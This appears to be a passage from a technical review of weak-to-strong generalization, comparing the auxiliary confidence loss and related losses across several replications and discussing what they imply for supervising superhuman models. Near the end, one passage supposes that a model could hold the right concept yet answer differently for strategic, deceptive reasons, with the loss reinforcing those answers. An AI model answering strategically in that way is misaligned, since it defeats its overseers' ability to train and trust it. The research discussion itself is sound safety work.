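So far the threshold has been 0.5, but Burns and colleagues set it separately for each batch so that exactly half of the student's predictions count as "yes". Their language experiments used batches of 32, so each batch had 16 "yes" and 16 "no" predictions. Suppose the student gives the four items in a smaller batch probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes". A threshold of 0.5 would harden all four to "yes". The batch rule puts the threshold between 0.7 and 0.8, so the last two harden to "no". An item's hardened prediction therefore depends on how its probability ranks within the batch, and can contradict the answer the student would give to that item alone.

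With a fixed threshold, if the student drifts into answering "yes" to everything and α is above 0.5, every target stays above 0.5 and training reinforces that answer. The batch rule prevents this because the self-prediction is always "no" in half of the targets.

The rule adds a prior, an assumption about how common each class is. The language datasets are approximately balanced, so the assumption is close to true on average, but individual batches vary. In random batches of 32 from a balanced dataset, the number of true "yes" items differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average. The rule would therefore give the wrong hardened prediction on about 7% of items even if the student ranked every item perfectly, and these errors would fall on the items ranked closest to the threshold.

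On unbalanced data, the half-and-half rule would be wrong far more often. If only 20% of items are "yes", it mislabels at least 30% of all items. Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the class shares from the supervisor's predictions in such cases. They consider the balancing practical only when there are few classes, and report that it made little difference in most settings but helped significantly in a few.

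The code that Burns and colleagues released follows the recommendation. It hardens the student's predictions so that the share of "yes" matches the average weak label in the batch. Whether the weak labels are soft or hardened therefore affects the student's self-predictions in the target, as well as the weak labels in it. In a batch with equal numbers of items labeled 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, soft labels would make about 60% of the self-predictions "yes", while hardened labels would make about 33% "yes". A supervisor whose average probability is too high or too low would also shift the student's hardened predictions, even on items where the student is right.

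EleutherAI's setup processed one item at a time, so it could not set the threshold by ranking predictions within a batch. It instead used the median of the student's 32 most recent predictions.

### Why the mixing weight starts at zero

Burns and colleagues increase α linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

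At the start of training, the student's answers carry little information about the task. Its new classifier starts with the pretrained model's weights for the tokens "0" and "1". The released code instead starts the classifier at zero, so every prediction is exactly 0.5, and the code's threshold rule hardens all of them to "no". This does no harm because α is also zero at the first step. If α started at 0.75, the first update would push almost every item toward "no", regardless of the supervisor's labels.

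The warm-up lets the student learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers count heavily. When the maximum is 0.75, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training, and when the maximum is 0.5, α reaches it at 20%. In the two-pass language experiments, these points fall at roughly 27% and 40% of the first pass. After that, training mostly reinforces the answers the student has already reached.

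The best warm-up length probably depends on how quickly the student learns the task and how quickly it starts to copy the supervisor's errors. If α rises too early, the loss reinforces answers that are close to guesses, and if it rises too late, the loss reinforces mistakes the student has already learned from the supervisor. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall during naive finetuning, which suggests there is a useful period in between, at least for students much stronger than their supervisors.

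The released code uses a different schedule. By default, α has a maximum of 0.5 and a warm-up over the first 10% of training, but the formula multiplies the maximum by the fraction of all training completed, not the fraction of the warm-up. As a result, α rises only to 0.05 during the warm-up and then jumps to 0.5. This looks like an oversight. With these defaults, training is nearly naive finetuning for the first tenth, then switches abruptly instead of making the gradual transition that soft labels allow.

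### Earlier methods that train a model on its own predictions

The loss comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some training items have labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) trained on the labeled items as usual and added a penalty on the entropy of the model's predictions for the unlabeled ones. They reasoned that unlabeled items are informative only when the classes overlap little. The penalty builds in the assumption of little overlap, and it favors a decision boundary that runs through regions with few items.

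Grandvalet and Bengio also suggested raising the weight of the penalty slowly, as the later warm-up does, to help training avoid poor solutions. They chose the final weight by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out some labeled items and checks predictions on them. When they made the assumption false by building artificial data whose true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, cross-validation gave a weight close to zero. Someone with only weak labels lacks this safeguard, because the held-out labels would contain the supervisor's errors.

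Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, replaced the entropy penalty with hardened predictions. He labeled each unlabeled item with the model's most probable class and recomputed these labels at every update. Their weight stayed at zero for an initial period and then rose linearly. Lee found this schedule very important, because too high a weight disturbs learning even from the labeled items, while too low a weight makes little use of the unlabeled ones. He described the method as equivalent to entropy minimization. Both methods reward confidence, but they act most strongly on different items, as the table of pushes shows.

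Both methods use self-predictions only for unlabeled items. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) applied them to labeled items, some with wrong labels. Their target mixes the given label with the network's current prediction. The soft version uses the network's probabilities, and the hard version uses its most probable class. They note that the soft version amounts to entropy minimization and that a temperature connects the two versions. They tested only the two ends of the temperature range, and the hard version did better.

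The hard version of Reed and colleagues' method uses a target of the same form as the auxiliary confidence loss, but gives much less weight to the model's own answer. On handwritten digits, the network's prediction made up 20% of the target in the hard version and 5% in the soft one. Even at 20%, the label always outweighs the prediction, so the network can discount a wrong label but not override it. Instead of using a warm-up, they started from a network already trained on the noisy labels. They warned that too much skepticism toward the labels could produce "a delusional agent". The auxiliary confidence loss, with a mixing weight of 0.5 or 0.75, relies much less on the labels, which seems reasonable only because a large pretrained student has more knowledge to draw on than their networks did.

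In *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) adjusted the correction for each item. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so items with a high loss early in training are more likely to be mislabeled. Their method fits a statistical model to the losses to estimate the probability that each label is wrong, then uses that probability to set how much the network's own prediction counts in the loss. A weak supervisor's errors may be harder to detect this way if they follow a simple pattern that the student learns as quickly as the task.

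### Variants of the loss

The batch threshold makes each item's target depend on the other items in its batch and is hard to extend beyond a few classes. Burns and colleagues tried a product target that avoids both problems. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class and rescales the results to sum to 1. With q = 0.8 and w = 0.3, the products are 0.24 for "yes" and 0.14 for "no", so the target for "yes" is 0.63. They suggest that this version might be adapted for generated text.

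The product target behaves differently from the mixed target of 0.65 as training continues. It lies below q whenever w is below 0.5, so each update moves the student further toward "no", and the pull does not end at any point above 0.5. A confident student is protected because the pull becomes small. At q = 0.95 it is only −0.06, compared with −0.65 under naive finetuning, so short training may end before the answer changes. Hardened weak labels remove this protection. If w is 0, the product for "yes" is 0 whatever the student predicts, and the loss is the same as naive finetuning on hardened labels.

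They also tried a geometric mean of the two probabilities, which gave no improvement. One reason may be that training toward this mean stops changing q when q = w, as naive finetuning does.

Reverse cross-entropy can replace the first term of the loss. Yao and colleagues, who had tested it on its own, also combined it with the confidence term. If α keeps its role, the push on the student becomes

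(1 − α) × q(1 − q) × ln(w/(1 − w)) + α(h − q)

The two terms no longer merge into one mixed target, because the reversed term uses the student's prediction as the label. In the worked example with α at 0.5, the push is +0.03, so the student becomes more confident in its "yes". But the supervisor's part of the push grows without limit as w approaches 0 or 1. At α = 0.5, a weak label below about 0.12 can still switch the student from "yes" to "no", which no soft label can do under the original loss. The combination therefore protects the student more against a hesitant supervisor but less against a very confident one.

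In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) offer theoretical support for both ideas. They prove that the student's expected error is at most the supervisor's error, minus a measure of how much the two models disagree, plus a remainder. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement that the student's gain depends on, so the student has to follow its supervisor without matching it. For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that students with lower-entropy predictions are more likely to surpass their supervisors. They also find that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive to the supervisor's uncertainty, and they propose combining it with ordinary cross-entropy. The entropy result is a reason to encourage confidence, but confident wrong answers also have low entropy.

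The next table applies the main versions to the worked example, in which the student starts at 0.8, the weak label is 0.3, and α is 0.5 where the loss uses it. The last column shows the prediction the student would end up with if it trained on that one item indefinitely with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

| Loss | First push | Where the student ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | −0.50 | 0.30 ("no") |
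| Auxiliary confidence loss | −0.15 | 0.65 ("yes") |
| Entropy penalty | −0.14 | 0.10 ("no") |
| Squared penalty | −0.20 | 0.20 ("no") |
| Product target | −0.17 | Close to 0 ("no") |
| Reverse cross-entropy alone | −0.14 | Close to 0 ("no") |
| Reverse cross-entropy with the confidence term | +0.03 | Close to 1 ("yes") |

Several versions of the loss start with almost the same push but end on opposite sides, so their differences should become clearer the longer training runs. In short training, they may all mainly limit how much the strong model imitates the weak supervisor.

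Two other variants change which items the student trains on, or how much its own answer counts. EleutherAI's confidence-window loss is ordinary cross-entropy, but it skips every item on which the student's probability is more than a set distance from 0.5. EleutherAI chose this distance to match the median confidence of the weak labels. If the distance is 0.2, a student at 0.8 gets no gradient from the item, while a student at 0.6 gets the full cross-entropy gradient. The loss therefore doesn't train the student against its confident answers, but it doesn't reinforce them either.

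Guo and colleagues vary the mixing weight α with the model's confidence instead of using one value for every item. They argue that a simple weighted combination is too crude when both the weak labels and the student's hardened predictions can be wrong. Their version addresses the main drawback of hardening, that a fixed α gives an answer the student is barely sure of as much weight as one it is almost certain of. Their version also depends more on how well the student's confidence predicts whether it is right.

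## What the confidence loss achieved in experiments

Burns and colleagues tested the auxiliary confidence loss on their 22 language datasets. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and on many datasets the student came close to its strong ceiling. GPT-4, the largest student, performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. They didn't use the largest model for tuning, so tuning probably doesn't explain this result.

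Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with naive finetuning. The loss also helped little or did harm in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size, and on some datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

These results all come from yes-or-no language tasks. The best chess results came from bootstrapping, in which each model in a chain of increasing size labels data for the next. For reward modeling, the best method first finetuned the student to predict the text of the responses, without using the human preferences between them.

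### How the loss changed what students copied

The confidence loss lowered the agreement between student and supervisor, mostly on items the supervisor had wrong. Suppose again that a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 items. A student that agrees with it on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the other 30 has 84% agreement and 78% accuracy. If the student copies only 8 of the 30 errors, agreement falls to 74% and accuracy rises to 88%.

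In a handful of the most successful settings, the student's agreement with its supervisor fell below the student's own accuracy, as it does in this example. On yes-or-no items, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its supervisor's errors.

Imitating the weak supervisor less does not by itself make a student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students imitated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, which all restrict what a student can learn from its labels, brought no significant improvement either. The confidence loss may work better because it also pushes the student toward its own answers, which are often right when the student is large.

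The confidence loss also reduced how much accuracy the student lost by overfitting to the weak labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, using correct labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 15 points under naive finetuning, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

Late imitation can explain only part of the improvement. Adding 15 points to the naive result of 25% gives roughly 40%, still far below 80%. The sum is approximate because the 15 points describe large gaps in general, but the remaining difference is big enough to suggest that the loss improves the student throughout training rather than only preserving its peak performance.

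Students copy some kinds of errors faster than others. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, students learned these errors much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. Such fast learning could be a problem for the confidence loss, because the student may learn the errors before the mixing weight finishes rising.

### Results with related losses

The entropy and squared penalties, which also reward confidence, helped in early experiments with linear probes. In full finetuning they generally did worse than the confidence loss. They gave negative results when the classes were very unbalanced or when Burns and colleagues left out the step that balances the student's predictions. Balancing may have mattered because a penalty that only rewards confidence can push a student toward answering "yes" to nearly everything.

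The product target, which multiplies the two models' probabilities, consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks but performed much worse than the confidence loss. These experiments were preliminary, and Burns and colleagues warn that they did not fully tune each method.

### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the confidence loss's mixing weight set to 0.5. It scored models by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" item above a randomly chosen "no" item. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets with a measurable performance gap between the weak and strong models.

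The statistical evidence was weak. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is above zero, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. Both were one-sided, meaning they tested only for an improvement. A test that only counts wins would give about 0.013 for 16 out of 21. The two reported tests also depend on the size of each difference, so their weaker results imply that the five losses tended to be larger than the 16 gains. The method may help on most datasets but still have little effect on average.

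EleutherAI's other two losses were the entropy penalty and the confidence window, which skips items on which the student is already confident. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy. The team also relabeled the training data with the finished student's predictions, trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, and repeated the process. This did not consistently improve performance either. The team suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly all of the strong model's knowledge of these tasks, at least for models of this size.

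### Stronger support on science questions

Cui and colleagues provide better evidence for the loss, having run each experiment three times with and without it. For classification, five supervisors with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters labeled science questions from the SciQ dataset for a student with 7.7 billion. Three of them also labeled CosmosQA, a dataset of reading questions that require common sense. The table also includes the slot-filling task described earlier, which used a different student of similar size.

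| Supervisor | SciQ PGR without the loss | With it | CosmosQA PGR without the loss | With it | Slot-filling PGR without the loss | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 50% | 61% | 8% | 7% | 30% | 15% |
| OPT-1.3B | 54% | 71% | 22% | 30% | −7% | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 42% | 51% | 16% | 40% | 32% | 17% |
| BLOOM-1B1 | 56% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested | 40% | 34% |
| TinyLlama | 60% | 64% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | −25% |

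On SciQ, the confidence loss raised PGR with every supervisor, by about 11 points on average. In four of the five cases, the gain in accuracy was at least twice its standard error. The CosmosQA results were mixed, with a large gain for one supervisor and almost no change for another.

The results on slot filling look worse, since PGR fell for four of the five supervisors. But the runs varied so much that none of the five differences in score reaches twice its standard error. The harm was clearer when the student trained on all five supervisors' labels at once, using a weighted average of the losses. In that setup, adding the confidence term lowered PGR from 61% to 33%.

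The confidence term's effect also depended on the loss it was added to. Cui and colleagues proposed a Bayesian loss, in which the student predicts a distribution over possible label probabilities instead of a single probability. With five supervisors on SciQ, averaging their cross-entropy losses reached a PGR of 64% and the Bayesian loss 63%. With the confidence term added, averaging reached 75% and the Bayesian loss 83%. On this task, the Bayesian loss therefore beat averaging only when combined with the student's own predictions.

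### Mixed results with a larger student

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared the losses on a Qwen-14B student trained on soft labels from either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The third dataset, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Each cell gives accuracy, with PGR in parentheses where it applies.

| Supervisor and dataset | Supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Product target | Strong ceiling |
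|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% (46%) | 82.2% (61%) | 81.6% (59%) | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% (4%) | 62.2% (−11%) | 61.0% (−16%) | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% (21%) | 73.4% (27%) | 73.4% (28%) | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% (45%) | 89.5% (59%) | 89.4% (58%) | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% (18%) | 82.5% (33%) | 82.5% (32%) | 89.9% |
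| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% (21%) | 81.3% (21%) | 83.0% (36%) | 89.7% |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases, made almost no difference in one, and substantially hurt performance on BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, where the student did worse than its supervisor. The largest gain here was 15 points, while the original paper reported gains of more than 50 points for its most extreme pair.

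The product target did much better than the original experiments would suggest. It closely matched the confidence loss in most cases and beat it by 15 points of PGR in one. The two losses push the model in similar ways at first, so similar results are plausible when training is short. The differences warrant some caution because the table gives no error ranges. PGR also magnifies small differences in accuracy when the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling is narrow. On SciQ with the stronger supervisor, for example, a gain of 1.4 points in accuracy equals 15 points of PGR.

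The same experiments included Guo and colleagues' loss, which adapts the mixing weight to confidence. It did worse than naive finetuning on all three datasets when GPT-2 was the supervisor, but helped on two of them when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor.

The paper's own method uses a classifier to estimate the probability that the student knows the answer to each item. If the probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted toward the labels of similar items. The method beat the confidence loss in all six cases, with PGRs of 71%, 41% and 45% on the three datasets when Qwen-1.8B was the supervisor.

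Part of that advantage comes from training the student on the classification task itself, which requires correct answers. The experimenters took these from ARC, another set of science questions. In a control experiment, they trained the student on the same task but did not use it to select labels. PGR was 64%, 33% and 30%, already higher than with the confidence loss on each dataset. Selection and smoothing then added 6 to 15 points.

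The classifier also transferred unevenly to other datasets. When trained only on ARC, it had a ROC AUC of 89% on SciQ and about 80% on CosmosQA, but 48% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Random guessing would score 50%.

### Small effects on preference data

Yao and colleagues tested the loss on CAI-Harmless, a dataset of preferences for harmless responses, using GPT-2 models of several sizes. Because their batches were small, they set the mixing weight to only 0.2 to limit the instability the confidence term can introduce. The loss improved the students slightly. Replacing the cross-entropy on the weak labels with its reversed form, while keeping the confidence term, consistently improved them further.

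Xu and colleagues used the same dataset and model family but found no consistent benefit from the confidence loss. Compared with cross-entropy, it changed accuracy by −0.24, +0.63 and −0.07 points for three pairs of models. The only gain was for the pair with the largest difference in size. Their own loss uses reverse cross-entropy where the supervisor's confidence is low and ordinary cross-entropy where it is high, and it gave the highest accuracy for all three pairs. They describe the confidence loss as harder to use because its warm-up needs careful tuning.

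All these students scored above 92%, so no loss could beat another by much. The results are weak evidence about harder preference data such as the ChatGPT comparisons, where naive finetuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

### Does the gap between the models explain the disagreement?

EleutherAI attributes its weak result mainly to the size of its models. The team estimated where its supervisor and student would fall on the original plots, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. The confidence loss had little effect in that region of the original plots either. Under the same assumptions, EleutherAI's student used about 256 times as much compute as its supervisor, while the widest gap in the original experiments was around ten million times. The placement is rough because many small open models train on far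 more text than the compute rule implies.

The other results fit this explanation only partly. Cui and colleagues found clear gains on SciQ with students only 5 to 10 times as large as their supervisors, a smaller gap than the 16-fold one between EleutherAI's models. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replacing the stronger supervisor with the weaker one left the gain on SciQ at 15 points, raised the gain on CosmosQA by 6 points, and turned a 15-point gain on BoolQ into a 15-point loss.

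GPT-2 was almost equally accurate on BoolQ and SciQ, at about 65%, and it supervised the same student on both. Under naive finetuning, the student recovered 46% of the gap on SciQ but only 4% on BoolQ, and the confidence loss widened this difference. The loss seems to help only when the student is already more accurate than its supervisor, since otherwise it reinforces answers that are no better than the weak labels.

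The CosmosQA experiments by Cui and colleagues suggest the same pattern. With the GPT2-Large supervisor, naive finetuning recovered only 8% of the performance gap, and the confidence loss brought no improvement. The loss did help with the other two supervisors. Two cases are not much evidence for a rule, but they match what one would expect from the form of the loss.

### The mixing weight

Differences in the mixing weight probably explain some of the smaller effects. Yao and colleagues used a weight of 0.2. At that weight, if the student answers "yes", the target favors "yes" only when the supervisor's probability of "yes" is above 0.375, so the loss can override only mild disagreement from the supervisor. At a weight of 0.5, the target favors the student's answer for any soft label.

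Burns and colleagues set the maximum weight on the student's own predictions to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The largest students also gained the most, but the comparison across sizes cannot separate the effect of model size from that of the higher weight.

The weight cannot be the whole explanation, however. EleutherAI used 0.5, a value at which smaller students in the original experiments also benefited little. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives 0.5 as the usual value and used the released code's default settings, yet its experiments produced both gains and losses of 15 points. Those defaults probably also included the sudden jump in the mixing weight after the first tenth of training, which could hurt a student that has learned little by then.

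Varying the mixing weight while holding the models and data fixed would resolve much of this uncertainty. The comparison should include naive finetuning with a tuned learning rate, because the confidence term also shrinks the gradient from the weak labels.

### The class balance built into the threshold

The original method sets the threshold for hardening the student's predictions so that half of them become "yes", which is close to the true proportion on balanced data. Some of the improvement could come from this information about class balance rather than from confidence.

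Whether such an improvement is visible depends on the metric. Suppose a student gives two "yes" items probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two "no" items 0.7 and 0.6. With a cutoff of 0.5, it answers "yes" every time, so its accuracy is 50%. Its ROC AUC is already perfect, because both "yes" items rank above both "no" items. If the loss moved the last two probabilities below 0.5, accuracy would double and ROC AUC would stay the same. Most of the benefit of better balance would therefore not show up in ROC AUC, which EleutherAI used, but it would show up in accuracy, which Burns and colleagues measured.

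This may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not most of it, since balancing had little effect in most of the original experiments. Cui and colleagues describe the student's target as its predicted class, with no balancing step, and still found accuracy gains on SciQ. Reporting both metrics for the same students would show how much of a gain comes from better ranking and how much from a better cutoff.

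### Tasks the student can already do

The loss might also work best on tasks that the strong model can do without finetuning. Burns and colleagues examined this on seven of their datasets by prompting pretrained models with a short instruction, either alone or with five solved examples. Most models did poorly, but the largest ones, given five examples, were competitive on many tasks with models finetuned on correct labels.

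A weak supervisor then supplied the answers to the five examples in the prompt. For the largest students, prompting with these weak examples matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

These results suggest a plausible reason why larger students benefited more. The loss reinforces the student's own answers, which helps when a large model's answers are already good but does slight harm when a small model's answers are poor. Burns and colleagues note that many of these tasks may have appeared in some form in the pretraining data. If the explanation is right, the loss should help a fixed pair of models more on datasets where the prompted student is more accurate. The original experiments cannot separate this effect from that of model size, because prompted accuracy rises with size.

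If the loss preserves what the student already does, it should hinder training when the weak labels are meant to change the student's behavior. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) gives some evidence of this from an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini was meant to adopt a style from a weaker model's answers without losing accuracy. The experimenters could not change the loss used to train GPT-4o-mini, so they approximated the confidence loss by including each training question twice, once with the weak model's answer and once with GPT-4o-mini's own. The student was more accurate than with ordinary weak training but picked up less of the style. Unlike with the real loss, the student's answers stay fixed during training, but the trade-off should be similar.

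### Whether the student's hardened target is responsible

The confidence loss can use hard or soft student predictions and hard or soft weak labels. Either choice could affect the result, but none of these experiments varies both independently.

EleutherAI came closest to isolating the effect of hardening the student's predictions. It tested two versions of the confidence loss with soft weak labels, one that hardens the student's predictions and one, the entropy penalty, that keeps them soft. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy, so any difference between them was probably small at that scale. But the hardened version also uses a moving threshold that roughly balances the classes, and the entropy penalty doesn't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hardening from that of the threshold. The same problem could affect the early experiments in which Burns and colleagues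 found the entropy penalty less effective.

Cui and colleagues compared hardened weak labels with soft ones for generated text, but they kept the confidence term in the loss throughout. Their result therefore cannot show whether that term makes the form of the weak label more or less important.

A full test would train the same student on soft and on hardened weak labels, pairing each in turn with no self-prediction, a soft self-prediction and a hardened one. It would also need several mixing weights, because accuracy should change gradually with the weight under soft weak labels, but mostly near 0.5 under hardened ones. The evidence so far, from Burns and colleagues' language tasks, EleutherAI and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, comes from experiments with soft weak labels, so the benefits they found may not carry over to hardened ones.

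## What the results imply for supervising superhuman systems

The experiments are relevant to AI safety only if their results also hold when people supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers hope that human labels would only have to indicate which of its existing concepts the model should use, and that soft labels or a confidence loss would help it avoid copying the errors in those labels.

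This inference assumes that the strong model already represents the intended concept and has difficulty imitating human errors. It also assumes that human uncertainty is informative on the questions that matter, and that developers can choose a label type and a mixing weight without knowing the correct answers.

### Does the strong model already have the concept?

The confidence loss reinforces whatever answer the student has reached, so it relies more than naive finetuning does on the student having the intended concept. The loss protects that concept from bad labels, but it would also protect a slightly different one if the student had that instead.

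Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. Their linear probe experiments give this some support. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe fitted with correct labels to a pretrained model's final-layer features averaged 72% accuracy, while full finetuning on correct labels reached 82%. Finetuning the model on weak labels before fitting the probe with correct ones raised the probe's accuracy to 78%, noticeably higher than that of students finetuned on weak labels alone. Training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features, even though the model did not always output them.

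These students' pretraining text came from people who could do such tasks well, an advantage that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. No such text exists for abilities beyond human level, so a superhuman model would have to acquire them in other ways, and they might be harder to draw out. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this worry, since the student network had seen no class labels in pretraining and still surpassed AlexNet, but its task was recognizing everyday objects, which people do easily.

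The best evidence for the premise comes from a method that uses no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. It also enforces simple consistency rules, for example that two different answers to one math problem cannot both be right. Models finetuned on these labels matched models finetuned on correct labels at judging math solutions and spotting common misconceptions. They beat models trained on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless.

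One of their tests came close to the superhuman case. Each question paired a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task was to pick the man's. Five annotators averaged 60% on 100 test pairs, while the unsupervised method reached 80%, the same as when the model was given correct labels. Giving it human-labeled examples led to lower accuracy, unsurprisingly, since only 53.8% of those labels were right. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model that had seen no human labels. It scored about as well overall as an assistant trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding.

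The same team built a task on which the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than guessing because nothing the model had learned about poem quality matched that preference.

A more troubling failure occurs when the model has the right concept but another one is more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with such competing features. In one, a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem. In another, political statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the more prominent feature even when the prompt specified the other, so they sorted the statements by political leaning instead of accuracy. Combining several methods helped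 only partly.

They did not test weak-to-strong training, which, unlike these methods, uses human labels. If those labels track accuracy better than they track political leaning, the student can learn from them which of the two is wanted. Labels cannot help in the same way when the competing concept is what people believe, because human labels fit that concept better than they fit the truth.

Two of their other challenges are directly relevant to the confidence loss. Safety data is often very unbalanced, so they included training sets of computer commands in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. The original threshold, which splits the examples in half, would be wrong on at least 49% of such a set. They also mixed math problems with political value judgments that have no correct answer, and a good method should score those judgments near the middle. The confidence loss pushes scores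 away from the middle. For example, if the human label is 0.5, the student's probability is 0.51 and the mixing weight is 0.75, the target is 0.875.

Results with a production model are mixed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw no clear gain when they transferred one of their AI agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4. They traced the problem to the pretrained model's own preferences between responses, which were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they only asked for a one-token choice between A and B. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* makes that explanation plausible, since its method judged the labels jointly and succeeded with the same model.

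Burns and colleagues also assume that a pretrained model will be intelligent without having long-term goals of its own, and so will not be deceptive. If that assumption is wrong, a model could represent the right concept accurately and still give different answers for strategic reasons, and the confidence loss would reinforce those answers like any others.

### Are human errors hard to imitate?

The artificial supervisors that Burns and colleagues built are the most direct test of this premise. Supervisors and students were both linear probes on the features that a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family computed for SciQ questions. The supervisors used some of the features and trained on 10,000 correctly labeled items, while the students used all of the features and trained on 13,000 other items.

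The student barely improved on supervisors whose errors it could reproduce exactly, but it was much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random. In a third version, the experimenters took the labels of a supervisor with 300 features and flipped some at random. The student was about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

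The third version is probably the closest to human labeling. People make slips, which vary from one rater to the next, and they also share misconceptions. Suppose that of 100 labels, 10 are wrong because of slips and 20 because of a shared misconception. A student that corrects every slip but learns the whole misconception scores 80. If the strong ceiling is 95, its PGR is (80 − 70)/(95 − 70), or 40%. A student can therefore have a respectable PGR and still make all of its supervisors' systematic errors.

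In full finetuning, Burns and colleagues compared a real weak model's labels with artificial label sets of the same accuracy. They made these sets by flipping correct answers on random items, on the longest or shortest questions, on the items where the strong ceiling model was least sure, or on those where it was most confidently right. Generalization varied widely among the sets. Random errors often did no lasting harm, and accuracy kept improving throughout training. Human errors are unlikely to be so harmless, because people reviewing complicated work probably make more mistakes on long or difficult items, and a student model could learn that pattern.

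When the experimenters wrote the supervisor's verdict into every question, the confidence loss failed almost as completely as naive finetuning.

| Method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average effect is indistinguishable from zero. Timing may explain the failure. A student can learn to copy the supervisor's printed verdicts within a few updates, while the weight on the student's own predictions rises over the first fifth of training. The student's predictions may therefore already match the supervisor's by the time they count heavily in the loss.

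A superhuman model could probably predict a human reviewer's judgment very well from the question alone, even though future prompts won't include that judgment. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, whereas their students had no pretraining in predicting small models' answers. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might reverse with human supervisors, because larger models predict people better. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in pretraining may make today's results look too good, and suggest checking them with supervisors such as third-grade children.

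In a somewhat encouraging experiment, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, gave online workers one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses to instructions, then finetuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them. When workers compared human responses with answers from models trained this way, they chose the model's answer with at least moderate confidence for more than 20% of the questions. In one case, a worker had explained "random forest" as a kind of woodland, while the model correctly described the machine learning method.

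The model had read many correct explanations, so it could easily avoid the mistakes that workers made in a hurry. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may not reproduce the errors people make when a task exceeds their ability. Their workers could also still compare answers fairly reliably, which people could not do with outputs they don't understand.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) treats imitation as a problem that better data can solve. It warns that removing wrong labels can also remove good questions, which leaves students weak on hard ones. Its two-stage method improves both labels and questions, and some students recovered the entire gap on two mathematical benchmarks. The supervisors were models, though, so the students had no special ability to predict them.

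### What a soft label from a person would be

A weak model produces a probability automatically, but a person usually just picks an answer, so a developer who wants soft human labels has to obtain the probabilities another way.

| Source of the probability | Meaning of a label of 0.6 for "yes" | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's stated confidence | The rater is 60% sure of "yes" | Mistakes the rater feels sure about |
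| Disagreement among raters | Three of five raters chose "yes" | Mistakes the raters share, and how sure each rater was |
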